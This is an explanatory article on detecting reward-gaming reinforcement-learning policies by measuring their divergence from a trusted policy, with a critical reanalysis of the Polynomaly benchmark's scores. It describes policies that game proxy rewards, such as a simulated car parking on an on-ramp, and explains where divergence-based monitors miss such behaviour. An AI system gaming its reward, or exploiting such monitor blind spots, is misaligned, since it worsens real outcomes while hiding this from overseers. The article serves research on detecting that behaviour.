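# Detecting reward-gaming policies by their distance from a trusted policy

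## What does it mean to catch a reward-gaming policy without seeing the true reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a formula scores the result, and training shifts the system towards actions that score well. The formula rarely captures everything the designers want. It scores something they can measure that usually goes along with what they want, and sometimes a system raises its score while making the real outcome worse. Researchers call this reward gaming, or reward hacking. One proposed safeguard is to keep a second system that people have already checked and found acceptable, and to raise an alarm when the new system's choices differ too much from it. This is attractive because it doesn't require measuring the real outcome.

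### A car that stops on the on-ramp

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated a motorway with an on-ramp. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and a neural network controls the rest. The network sets the acceleration of each of its cars based on the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind.

That network is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, or *state*. Here, the state is the positions and speeds of the cars. The policy's probabilities for the actions available in one state are its *action distribution*. For example, when a gap opens beside a car, the policy might give accelerating a high probability and braking a low one. A *rollout* is one recorded run of the policy from start to finish.

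The designers want short commutes. Their *true reward*, the score that captures what they want, rises as the average commute gets shorter (it also penalises acceleration). For training, Pan and colleagues replaced commute time with the average speed of all the cars. Average speed is the *proxy reward*, the measurable score that training maximises. The substitution seems harmless because people usually get home sooner when traffic moves faster.

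The small networks trained this way learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. The large ones stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. Average speed went up, because cars on the motorway far outnumber cars on the ramp and no longer had to brake for merging traffic. But the average commute got longer, because the people on the ramp never reached their destinations.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reran the on-ramp example and measured each policy's true reward. A policy that imitates human driving scored about −2,280, where closer to zero is better. The policy trained on average speed scored −57,380, roughly 25 times worse. A policy trained directly on the true reward, which is possible only in a simulator, scored −930. Human-like driving was therefore acceptable but some way short of the best available.

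*Reward gaming* means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward, relative to some other policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) allows a comparison between any two policies, so a proxy is hackable if some switch from one policy to another raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The paper proves that, once policies may choose their actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. Almost every proxy is therefore hackable, so better reward design will not solve the problem by itself, and it makes sense to check the trained policies as well.

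Laidlaw and colleagues use a less strict test with a fixed point of comparison. Write $J(\pi, R)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ collects under a reward function $R$, with later rewards counting for less. A policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy is gaming it when

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R),$$

where $R$ is the true reward and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is some existing policy, such as the imitation of human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on the same test in one of its proofs. It suits detection well, because it supplies a line for a policy to fall below. If the optimised policy is worse than the old one, the designers would have done better to keep the old one. A half-trained policy that simply drives badly is a different and easier problem: its proxy reward is poor too, so anyone watching the score can tell.

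### Why nobody just checks the true reward

In a simulator, it is easy to measure commute times and reject any policy that lengthens them. Outside one, as Pan and colleagues point out, the true reward in tasks like traffic control or epidemic response may be observable only sporadically, or never. Cost is one reason. A city that cannot afford to monitor speeds on every road might monitor only its motorways, and a policy that pushes congestion onto side streets will then look like a success.

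Other true rewards are hard to measure even with a large budget. The designers of a recommender system may care about their users' well-being, but they can only count clicks and watch time. In other cases, nobody has managed to write down the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to weigh arrival time against passenger comfort, traffic law and many other factors. Recent work still treats the lack of direct access to the true reward as normal. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, assumes that designers must train on a stand-in that they write by hand or infer from noisy human feedback.

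The on-ramp case shows why the behaviour of the last few models can't be relied on to predict the next one's. Pan and colleagues call this kind of change a phase transition, meaning a threshold in capability at which behaviour changes in kind and the true reward drops sharply. They tested nine proxies across four simulated settings. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five it fell suddenly as the networks grew. An engineer who had charted only the small, merging policies would have had no reason to expect the next size up to park on the ramp. The proxy reward jumps at the same threshold, so an engineer watching it would see an apparent improvement. Skalse and colleagues describe a similar pattern in which both rewards climb together as optimisation proceeds, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps climbing.

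### The detection task

Pan and colleagues framed the problem as a task for a detector that receives two policies. The *trusted policy* has a true reward that people have verified to be acceptable, though not maximal. (Other papers call it the reference, base or safe policy.) The detector must decide whether the other policy, the *candidate policy*, is acceptable or problematic, without any information about the candidate's true reward. The researchers know the true reward because they built the simulation, but they use it only to score the detector's answers.

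The detectors that Pan and colleagues tried all record rollouts of the candidate policy and, at regular points in each rollout, compare its action distribution with the trusted policy's in the same state. On the ramp, for example, the candidate might put nearly all its probability on standing still while the trusted policy puts most of its own on pulling into a gap. The detectors measure this disagreement with a *divergence*, a number that is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they separate. They then combine the divergences over the rollouts into a single score and flag the candidate if its score exceeds a threshold.

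The general scheme comes from anomaly detection. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel used it to test whether an input to a neural network comes from a different distribution than the network's training data. Pan and colleagues ask a similar question about a whole policy.

The method works only if reward gaming looks different from trusted behaviour and acceptable behaviour looks similar to it. The on-ramp example easily meets the first condition. As Laidlaw and colleagues note, human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on on-ramps, so a car that does this stands out.

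There is also a more general argument for measuring distance from a trusted policy. Designers choose a proxy with some typical range of behaviour in mind, and the proxy deserves trust only within that range. Laidlaw and colleagues found that average speed and the true reward were positively correlated over human-like driving, while Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation over policies being trained to maximise average speed. Whether average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes therefore depends on the driving policy. Distance from trusted driving gives a rough measure of how far a policy has moved from the conditions in which its proxy made sense. The measure is rough because a policy could do damage through a slight change in its actions, repeated often or made at a bad moment.

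The condition on acceptable behaviour is less likely to hold. The trusted policy is only acceptable, so any candidate that does better must behave differently. In the simulation of Laidlaw and colleagues, the policy that reached −930 must have driven differently from the imitation of human drivers, which reached −2,280. A detector that measures only distance cannot tell an improvement from a deterioration at the same distance from the trusted policy.

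### Marking the detector's answers

Suppose a detector scores five candidates for the on-ramp. The candidates and their scores are invented.

| Candidate | Behaviour | Correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stops on the ramp for good | gaming | 0.80 |
| B | merges, but leaves far longer gaps than the trusted policy | acceptable | 0.60 |
| C | crawls up the ramp and merges only when the motorway is empty | gaming | 0.50 |
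| D | merges slightly earlier than the trusted policy | acceptable | 0.30 |
| E | merges almost exactly as the trusted policy does | acceptable | 0.10 |

With the threshold at 0.40, the alarm sounds for A, B and C. The alarm for B is a *false positive*, an alarm on an acceptable policy. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are for gaming policies, here two out of three. *Recall* is the share of gaming policies that the detector catches, here two out of two, or 100%. At a threshold of 0.70, only A sets off the alarm. Precision rises to 100%, but recall falls to 50% because the detector misses C.

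The *F-1 score* folds the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The F1 score is 0.80 at the lower threshold and 0.67 at the higher one. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so perfect recall cannot make up for very low precision.

Pan and colleagues report the *maximum* F-1, the best value over all possible thresholds, which in this example is 0.80. This somewhat overstates how well a detector would do in practice, because finding the best threshold requires the correct labels, which a real user doesn't have. The maximum F-1 also depends heavily on the mix of policies in the test. A useless detector that flags all five candidates has a precision of 40% and a recall of 100%, so its F-1 is 0.57. If four of the five had been gaming,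 the same detector would reach 0.89.

The other common measure, *AUROC*, doesn't use a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen gaming policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. The table has two gaming policies (A and C) and three acceptable ones (B, D and E), which makes six pairs. A outscores all three acceptable policies, while C outscores D and E but not B. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

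The initials stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". That curve plots the share of gaming policies caught against the share of acceptable policies wrongly flagged as the threshold loosens. The area under it equals the fraction of correctly ordered pairs, with ties counting one half, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains for the general case. The number is coarse in a small test, since with six pairs a single reversal lowers it by 17 percentage points.

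A detector can also have a high AUROC and still miss most hacks. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) gives figures for a language model that judged recorded runs of AI agents with the agents' written reasoning blanked out. The model's AUROC was about 92%, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the honest runs, it caught only 44% of the hacks. If 10 runs in every 1,000 were hacks, a judge with those error rates would catch about four of them and raise about 50 false alarms.

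## How is the distance between two policies measured?

Divergences are easiest to follow in the epidemic simulation that Pan and colleagues used, because its policy has only three actions. Each simulated day, the policy receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and then raises, lowers or keeps the level of social-distancing rules.

Suppose that on one day the candidate gives those three actions the probabilities $P = (0.7, 0.1, 0.2)$, while the trusted policy, given the same test results, gives them $Q = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6)$. The candidate will probably tighten the rules, and the trusted policy will probably leave them alone.

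### Three divergences

The most common measure in information theory is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

Imagine an observer who expects the trusted policy's probabilities but is actually watching the candidate. Unlikely actions surprise the observer more than likely ones, and the KL divergence is the average extra surprise that comes from having the wrong expectations. Nielsen (2025), in *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence*, describes it as the information lost when $Q$ stands in for $P$. In the example it is

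$$0.7 \ln 3.5 + 0.1 \ln 0.5 + 0.2 \ln \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.588.$$

The result is in *nats* because the logarithm is natural (base-2 logarithms give bits). Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result to 0.547, so the KL divergence depends on which policy comes first.

It also has no upper limit. *Geometric Jensen-Shannon Divergence Between Gaussian Measures On Hilbert Space* (Minh and Nielsen, 2025) defines it as infinite whenever $P$ gives some probability to an outcome that has zero probability under $Q$. This can happen even when two policies are nearly identical. If the trusted policy never raises restrictions and the candidate does so with probability 0.001, the divergence from candidate to trusted policy is infinite, while the divergence in the other direction is about 0.001.

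Neural networks usually turn their outputs into probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so an infinite divergence is unlikely. But very small probabilities, which training does little to make accurate, can still determine the score. If the candidate always takes an action to which the trusted policy gives a probability of one in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats. At one in a trillion, it is 27.6 nats.

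The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

$M$ gives every action at least half the probability that $P$ or $Q$ gives it, so no ratio inside the logarithm can exceed 2. The divergence therefore can't exceed $\ln 2$, which is about 0.693 nats or exactly one bit. The coin toss gives another way to understand this limit. If a fair coin toss decides which of the two policies acts, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is how much information a single action gives, on average, about the result of the toss. That result contains only one bit of information, so the divergence can't be larger.

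In the example $M = (0.45, 0.15, 0.40)$. The two KL terms are 0.130 and 0.139, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.134 nats.

The other measure that Pan and colleagues used compares the square roots of the probabilities:

$$H^2(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \left( \sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)} \right)^2 = 1 - \sum_a \sqrt{P(a)\,Q(a)}.$$

It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no action in common. Here it is $1 - (0.3742 + 0.1414 + 0.3464) \approx 0.138$.

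Pan and colleagues call this quantity the Hellinger distance, but most texts call it the *squared* Hellinger distance (e.g. Nishiyama's *A Tight Lower Bound for the Hellinger Distance*, 2020, and *Locality-Sensitive Hashing for f-Divergences*, 2019). The Hellinger distance proper is its square root, as in *Information divergences and likelihood ratios of Poisson processes and point patterns* (2024), and would be 0.371 in the example. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) leaves out the factor of one half, which doubles the squared distance. Comparing figures across papers therefore requires checking which version each one uses.

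The squared Hellinger distance shares the main advantage of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is that tiny probabilities can't blow it up. For the two nearly identical policies that had an infinite KL divergence, it is only 0.0005. The two measures also tend to agree with each other. When $P$ and $Q$ are close, both come to roughly

$$\frac{1}{8} \sum_a \frac{(P(a) - Q(a))^2}{Q(a)},$$

with the Jensen–Shannon divergence in nats. So the choice between them probably matters less than what the detector does with the numbers afterwards.

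### From one state to a whole policy

The procedure of Pan and colleagues goes like this:

1. Run the candidate policy from start to finish, 5 times in a traffic task or 32 times in the epidemic task.
2. Stop at every tenth step in traffic, and at every step in the epidemic.
3. Give the candidate's current state to both policies and read off their action distributions.
4. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the squared Hellinger distance between the two.
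5. Combine the results into one score, by taking either their mean or their range.

The trusted policy never acts. It only supplies the probabilities with which it *would* have acted, had it found itself where the candidate is. With the mean as the final step, the score is

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_i),\; \pi_{\text{trusted}}(\cdot \mid s_i)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the candidate, $D$ is the chosen measure, $s_1, \dots, s_N$ are the sampled states from the candidate's rollouts, and $\pi(\cdot \mid s_i)$ is the candidate's action distribution in state $s_i$.

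A traffic rollout lasts 270 steps, with a comparison every ten steps, so five rollouts give 135 comparisons. An epidemic rollout lasts 200 steps, with a comparison at every step, so 32 rollouts give 6,400. The traffic detector therefore has far less data, and a lapse of fewer than ten steps can fall between two comparisons and not directly affect the score.

### Mean against range

Suppose the candidate has the probabilities $P$ from the example on 10 days of a 200-day epidemic and agrees exactly with the trusted policy on the other 190. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence is $10 \times 0.134 / 200$, or about 0.007. The range (the largest value minus the smallest) is 0.134. The mean is small even though badly timed restrictions on those 10 days might cause most of the damage in the run.

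Two more hypothetical candidates show what each summary misses. For simplicity, let the trusted policy have the probabilities $Q$ every day.

| Candidate | Mean divergence | Range |
|---|---|---|
| has $P$ on 10 days, matches the trusted policy on 190 | 0.007 | 0.134 |
| has $(0.26, 0.26, 0.48)$ every day | 0.007 | 0 |
| has $P$ every day | 0.134 | 0 |

The mean distance can be the same for a policy that departs sharply from the trusted one on a few days and a policy that always differs slightly. The range distinguishes these two, but it gives a policy that departs sharply every day the same perfect score as one that never departs.

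Real divergences vary from state to state, so the range won't be exactly zero. Still, a car that parks on a ramp could come fairly close to the pattern in the last row. If the two policies disagree by about the same amount at every check, the range will be small. It will be large only if the rollout also includes states where they agree, such as when the car is still approaching the ramp.

The range is also weak because it depends on only two comparisons, the highest and the lowest, so one unusual state can make it large. If the detector pools all its rollouts, recording more can only widen the range, whereas the mean stabilizes as data accumulate. Pan and colleagues don't specify whether they take the range within each rollout or across all of them, and with 32 rollouts this could make a real difference.

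The upper limit on the Jensen–Shannon divergence protects the detector from meaningless tiny probabilities, but it also reduces the effect of rare, extreme disagreements. In a mean over 200 days, a single day can add at most $0.693/200$, or about 0.0035, however extreme the candidate's action. With the KL divergence, a day at 13.8 nats would add 0.069.

The square root in the Hellinger distance affects the ranking. The mean squared distance is about 0.007 for both the candidate with ten bad days and the one with a slight constant difference. If the detector takes the square root in each state before averaging, the means become 0.019 and 0.085, so the slightly different policy scores more than four times as high. Pan and colleagues leave the root out, which suits a detector meant to catch occasional sharp deviations.

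### When the action is an acceleration

The traffic policy doesn't choose from a short list. It sets an acceleration, which can take any value within limits, so the sums above become integrals. Policies for such tasks commonly output a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean $m$ (the acceleration the policy favours) and a standard deviation $\sigma$ (how much it varies around that). For two normal distributions the squared Hellinger distance has an exact formula, which Nishiyama gives. Write $v$ for the average of the two variances, $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_Q^2$. Then

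$$H^2 = 1 - \sqrt{\sigma_P \sigma_Q / v}\;\, e^{-(m_P - m_Q)^2 / (8v)}.$$

Suppose the trusted policy's mean acceleration is 1 metre per second squared, the candidate's is 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The square root is then 1, the exponential is $e^{-0.5}$, and the distance is $1 - e^{-0.5} \approx 0.393$.

The distance depends heavily on the policies' standard deviations. Suppose two policies' favoured accelerations differ by only 0.1, which a passenger would hardly notice. Their squared distance is 0.005 if both have a standard deviation of 0.5, 0.118 if both have 0.1, and almost exactly 1, the maximum, if both have 0.01. Policies often become less random during training, so a detector that uses this distance could raise an alarm over two well-trained policies that drive almost identically. It also couldn't distinguish that trivial difference from a dangerous one, because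 both would score close to 1. A difference in randomness alone also adds distance. Two policies that favour the same acceleration, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other of 0.1, have a squared distance of 0.38.

If the simulator cuts off accelerations that a real car could not manage, the distributions are no longer quite normal. Nishiyama proves a lower bound that holds for any shape:

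$$H^2 \ge 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{(m_P - m_Q)^2}{(m_P - m_Q)^2 + (\sigma_P + \sigma_Q)^2}}.$$

For the policies that favour 0 and 1, this bound guarantees a distance of at least 0.293. When the means are equal, the bound is zero and therefore uninformative.

The distance also depends on the number of cars. In one of the traffic networks, a motorway that narrows from four lanes to one, the policy may control up to four cars. Nielsen gives the formula for a related quantity, the *Bhattacharyya distance* $B$, between normal distributions over several variables, and $H^2 = 1 - e^{-B}$. If the policy chooses each car's acceleration independently given the state, the cars' values of $B$ add up. Four cars that each differ from the trusted policy by 0.118 have a joint distance of 0.393, the same as the single car above whose favoured acceleration was off by one metre per second squared. A threshold tuned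 on one car would therefore be too low for four.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is harder to compute for continuous actions. The average of two different normal distributions is not normal, and nobody has found an exact formula for the entropy (the average surprise) of such a mixture, as Nielsen explains. The divergence therefore has no exact formula either, and a detector has to approximate it by numerical integration or by drawing random actions from each policy and averaging the logarithms. For the policies that favour 0 and 1, numerical integration gives about 0.337 nats.

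A KL divergence can't be negative, but a plain sampling estimate of one can be, by chance. Nielsen recommends an extended formula that prevents this. For actions drawn from $P$, the detector averages $\ln(P/Q) + Q/P - 1$ instead of $\ln(P/Q)$. This expression is never negative, and the added terms average out to zero over many draws. To estimate the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the detector does the same with $M$ in place of $Q$, then repeats the process for actions drawn from the trusted policy.

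A variant called the *geometric* Jensen–Shannon divergence does have an exact formula. It replaces the ordinary average $M$ with a rescaled geometric mean of the two distributions, which is itself normal when $P$ and $Q$ are, but it has no upper limit. For favoured accelerations of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.1, the geometric version is 12.5 nats, while the ordinary one can never exceed 0.693.

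### The candidate chooses the states

The Jensen–Shannon divergence and the squared Hellinger distance are both symmetric in $P$ and $Q$, but the procedure as a whole treats the two policies differently because every state in the comparison comes from the candidate's rollouts. If the trusted policy generated the rollouts instead, the detector would compare the policies in different states and might produce a different result.

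It makes sense to generate the rollouts with the candidate policy, because its harmful behaviour may appear only in situations that the trusted policy never reaches. For example, if a candidate drives normally until traffic has come to a standstill and only then behaves strangely, the trusted policy's rollouts might not reveal the problem.

But this means the detector may evaluate the trusted policy in states that it never encountered in training. In the epidemic task, Pan and colleagues found that a larger model tightened restrictions earlier than a smaller one, before there were clear signs of infection. The larger model's rollouts therefore include days with strict rules and few patients in intensive care. A small trusted policy that reacts later may have encountered almost no such days in training. A neural network returns probabilities for any input, so the detector will always have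 a $Q$, but training did nothing to make $Q$ sensible in unfamiliar states. That $Q$ may happen to be close to the distribution of a candidate that is gaming its reward, or far from that of a harmless one.

The detector's score can be misleading even when the trusted policy is sensible, because it compares what the two policies would do next and ignores how the car reached its current state. Suppose the candidate stops at the end of the ramp when it could have merged, and dense traffic then closes every gap. Any careful driver would now stay put. The trusted policy would also stay put, so each further check adds almost nothing to the score, even though the trusted policy would not have stopped there in the first place. Comparing how often each policy reaches each state could pick up this difference.

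## How well did the detectors do on the Polynomaly benchmark?

Pan and colleagues built the Polynomaly benchmark to test their detectors, and the detectors did poorly on it. Polynomaly has five tasks and 74 policies, 38 of which are problematic. They tried three detectors: the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence, the mean squared Hellinger distance, and the range of the squared Hellinger distance. The best AUROC on any task was 88.9% and the worst was 45.2%, which is slightly worse than guessing. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

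### What the benchmark contains

Each task pairs a simulation with a flawed proxy reward. Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of various sizes on that proxy. The detector compares each of these candidates with a trusted policy, and the choice of trusted policy matters a good deal.

| Task | What is wrong with the proxy | Policies | Problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighted | gives one part of the goal too little weight | 10 | 7 |
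| Merge, narrow scope | measures speed only near the merge | 16 | 9 |
| Merge, speed for commute | rewards average speed instead of short commutes | 23 | 7 |
| Bottleneck, misweighted | gives one part of the goal too little weight | 12 | 9 |
| Epidemic | ignores the political cost of restrictions | 13 | 6 |

In all four traffic tasks, the designers want short commutes and gentle acceleration. Under the narrow-scope proxy, a policy can score well by keeping traffic moving near the merge, regardless of what happens further away. The third task is the on-ramp case.

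The misweighted tasks are harder to interpret because it is unclear which proxy each one used. Pan and colleagues studied two misweighted traffic proxies, one that penalised acceleration too lightly and one that penalised lane changes too lightly. The lane-change proxy seems a natural fit for the bottleneck, where four lanes narrow to one, but that pairing is an inference. In their main experiments, the acceleration proxy caused no misalignment, so if one of the two tasks used it, some of that task's "problematic" policies may just drive badly rather than game the reward.

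For the epidemic, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a true reward that balances infection severity against political disruption and abrupt policy changes. A reward without the political part penalizes strict rules less, which is consistent with the larger model tightening restrictions before there were clear signs of infection.

One author labelled each policy acceptable or problematic based on its true reward, and the team removed policies whose label was ambiguous. Relying on a single labeller is less worrying here because the true reward is a number, but the labeller still had to decide how low it had to be for a policy to count as problematic. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) used three experts to label recorded runs of reinforcement-learning systems.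 Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.85 overall but 0.76 for the vaguest category of gaming.

Removing the ambiguous policies probably made the test easier. A real user would also have to judge the borderline cases, where a detector would help most.

The candidates' sizes also complicate the results. Pan and colleagues had found that larger networks were more likely to game their rewards, so a detector that only counted parameters might have done fairly well. Comparing the distance scores with that baseline would have been useful, because a score that merely rises with network size gives the user no information beyond the parameter count.

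### The scores

These are the AUROCs that Pan and colleagues report:

| Task | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighted | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, narrow scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed for commute | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The two means have identical AUROCs on three of the five tasks, roughly as expected from divergences that nearly agree when distributions are close. Switching from the mean to the range makes a much larger difference than switching divergences. The means do better on three tasks and the range does better on the other two, so there is no obvious choice for a user who has to pick one detector in advance.

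The range has the highest average over the five tasks (73.4%, against 71.9% for the mean Hellinger distance and 68.5% for the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence) but loses most of them, so the averages don't settle which detector is best. Röchner, Rothlauf and colleagues (2025) criticise this kind of averaging in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*. They wrote a deliberately crude detector that counts how many of an observation's features fall in the top or bottom 5% of the training data. It came second of five methods on a widely used collection of datasets, ahead of two neural-network methods. Yet it can't detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because no single feature of that anomaly is extreme. A detector with a good average can therefore be a poor choice for an application whose anomalies are the kind it misses.

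The most disappointing result is for the on-ramp task. A car that parks on a ramp should be easy to spot, but the detectors that used mean divergence were close to guessing on the task with the proxy that led to this behavior. Pan and colleagues' scores don't show why. The parked car may soon find itself in traffic where the trusted policy would also stay put, so the two policies would agree for most of the rollout. The acceptable policies may also differ a lot from the trusted one, for example because they are less random or merge at a different point. Either would bring the mean divergences of the acceptable and reward-gaming policies closer together.

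### Why the range won on the epidemic task

On the epidemic task, the range put 37 of the 42 pairs of policies in the right order, compared with 25 for the mean Hellinger distance and 19 for the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence. The gaming policies therefore didn't disagree with the trusted policy much more on average than the acceptable ones did, but their disagreement varied more from day to day.

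An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the gaming candidate is the one from the earlier epidemic example that departs sharply from the trusted policy on 10 days out of 200, with a mean Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.007 and a range of 0.134. An acceptable candidate changes the restrictions somewhat more often than the trusted policy does. Each day it raises, lowers or keeps them with probabilities $(0.3, 0.3, 0.4)$, compared with $(0.2, 0.2, 0.6)$ for the trusted policy. Its mean divergence is 0.020 and its range is 0.

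The mean gives the acceptable candidate a score about three times as high as the gaming one, while the range ranks the two correctly. Ignoring political cost could plausibly produce such short bursts of disagreement, because the proxy and the true reward differ most when restrictions are strict and infections are few, which happens on only some days. On the other days, training on the proxy gives a policy little incentive to behave unusually.

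This is a guess about the mechanism, though it agrees with the scores. Pan and colleagues also report a maximum F-1 of 0.923 for the range on this task. With six gaming policies, a detector can only get that score by flagging all six plus one acceptable policy. Together with the AUROC, this determines the ranking almost completely. Six of the seven acceptable policies scored below every gaming policy, and the seventh scored above five of the six gaming ones. The range therefore separated the groups almost perfectly, but a user who investigated the most suspicious policies first would have reached the misranked acceptable policy first or second.

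### F-1 scores that flagging everything would match

A maximum F-1 of 0.824 or 0.857 sounds respectable, but these scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. The natural one is the detector that flags every policy. If a share $p$ of the policies is problematic, its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}.$$

Pan and colleagues don't report this baseline, but it follows from their counts. In the order of the tasks above, it is 0.824, 0.720, 0.467, 0.857 and 0.632. The on-ramp task has a low baseline because only 7 of its 23 policies are problematic. On the other four tasks, where close to half or more are problematic, the baseline is hard to beat:

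| Task | Flag everything | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighted | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Merge, narrow scope | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.720 |
| Bottleneck, misweighted | 0.857 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.857 |
| Epidemic | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.923 |

Five of these twelve scores equal the baseline, which is the F-1 from flagging everything. A maximum F-1 can never fall below that, because the lowest possible threshold also flags everything. In these five cases, no threshold in the search did better.

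Most of the scores above the baseline aren't much more useful. An F-1 of 0.900 on the bottleneck task is possible only if the detector flags 11 of the 12 policies: all nine problematic ones and two of the three acceptable ones. On the narrow-scope task, a score of 0.818 means flagging 13 of the 16 policies, including four of the seven acceptable ones. On the epidemic task, the detector based on mean Jensen–Shannon divergence scores 0.706 while flagging five of the seven acceptable policies. Nobody would want to use a detector with these false-alarm rates, but when problematic policies are this common, such thresholds can give a higher F-1 score than stricter ones.

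If seven policies are problematic, three are acceptable and no scores are tied, any ranking with the first row's AUROC of 81.0% has a threshold at which F-1 is at least 0.857, so the reported 0.824 is too low to be the best over all thresholds. Pan and colleagues may have searched only some thresholds. The detectors probably did slightly better than the baseline on this task, and the AUROC is safer to rely on than the F-1.

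All these F-1 scores are also raised by choosing the threshold using the labels. Akter and colleagues avoided this by choosing thresholds on one part of their labelled runs and measuring performance on another. That would be difficult with Polynomaly, because a task with three acceptable policies has too few to set any aside for choosing a threshold. There is also no reason to expect a threshold from one task to suit another, since the number of cars and the randomness of the policies both change the scale of the distances.

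Polynomaly's mix of policies is also unrealistic, because just over half of them are problematic and gaming is probably much rarer among the policies a developer would want to check. Akter and colleagues found gaming in 21.3% of their labelled runs, even though some of their test environments were built to encourage it. At that rate, flagging every policy would give an F-1 of only 0.35.

### How much of this is luck?

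AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of policies in the same way, but it is very noisy with so few policies. The AUROC of 81.0% on the first task means the detector ordered 17 of 21 pairs correctly. One more mistake would have lowered it to 76.2%, the same as the range's AUROC.

A standard formula, due to Hanley and McNeil, estimates how much an AUROC would vary if somebody repeated the test with fresh policies of the same kind. Write $A$ for the AUROC, $n_g$ for the number of gaming policies and $n_a$ for the number of acceptable ones. The squared standard error is

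$$\frac{A(1-A) + (n_g - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_a - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_g\, n_a},$$

where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. The two extra terms are there because the pairs aren't independent: each gaming policy appears in several of them, and so does each acceptable one. If one gaming policy happens to get a low score, it spoils several pairs at once.

With $A = 17/21$, $n_g = 7$ and $n_a = 3$, the standard error is about 0.14. The 95% interval, two standard errors either way, runs from about 52% to past 100%. The formula is a rough approximation for samples this small, but the data are clearly compatible with both a detector that barely works and one that is nearly perfect.

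For small samples it is also possible to count exactly. There are 120 ways to arrange seven gaming and three acceptable policies in a ranking, and 11 of them get at least 17 pairs right. So a detector that assigned scores at random would do this well about 9% of the time. Similar counts for the rest of the table give these results:

- The range on the epidemic task (37 of 42 pairs) would happen by luck about 1% of the time.
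- Each of the means on the bottleneck task (24 of 27 pairs) would happen about 3% of the time.
- Each of the other twelve scores would happen more than 5% of the time.

The table has fifteen scores, and the best of them is more likely to look good by luck than those percentages suggest. The range's win on the epidemic task is the strongest single result in the benchmark, but nobody predicted it, so it calls for caution.

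Still, distance from the trusted policy is probably related to gaming on average. Four of the five scores for the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence are above 50%, as are all five for the range. A standard way of combining the five tasks gives about a 1% chance that random scores would do as well as the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence, and about 0.1% for the range. This calculation treats the policies as independent, which favors the detectors, because all the candidates in a task learned from the same proxy in the same simulation. The benchmark is too small to show how strong the relationship is, or on which kinds of task it holds.

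These calculations don't include other sources of noise. The traffic detectors use only five rollouts per policy, so a rerun could change the scores of the same policies.

### How an AUROC can fall below 50%

The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 45.2% on the epidemic task, which means it usually rated the acceptable policy in a pair as more suspicious than the gaming one. The standard error is about 17 percentage points, so this score is indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance.

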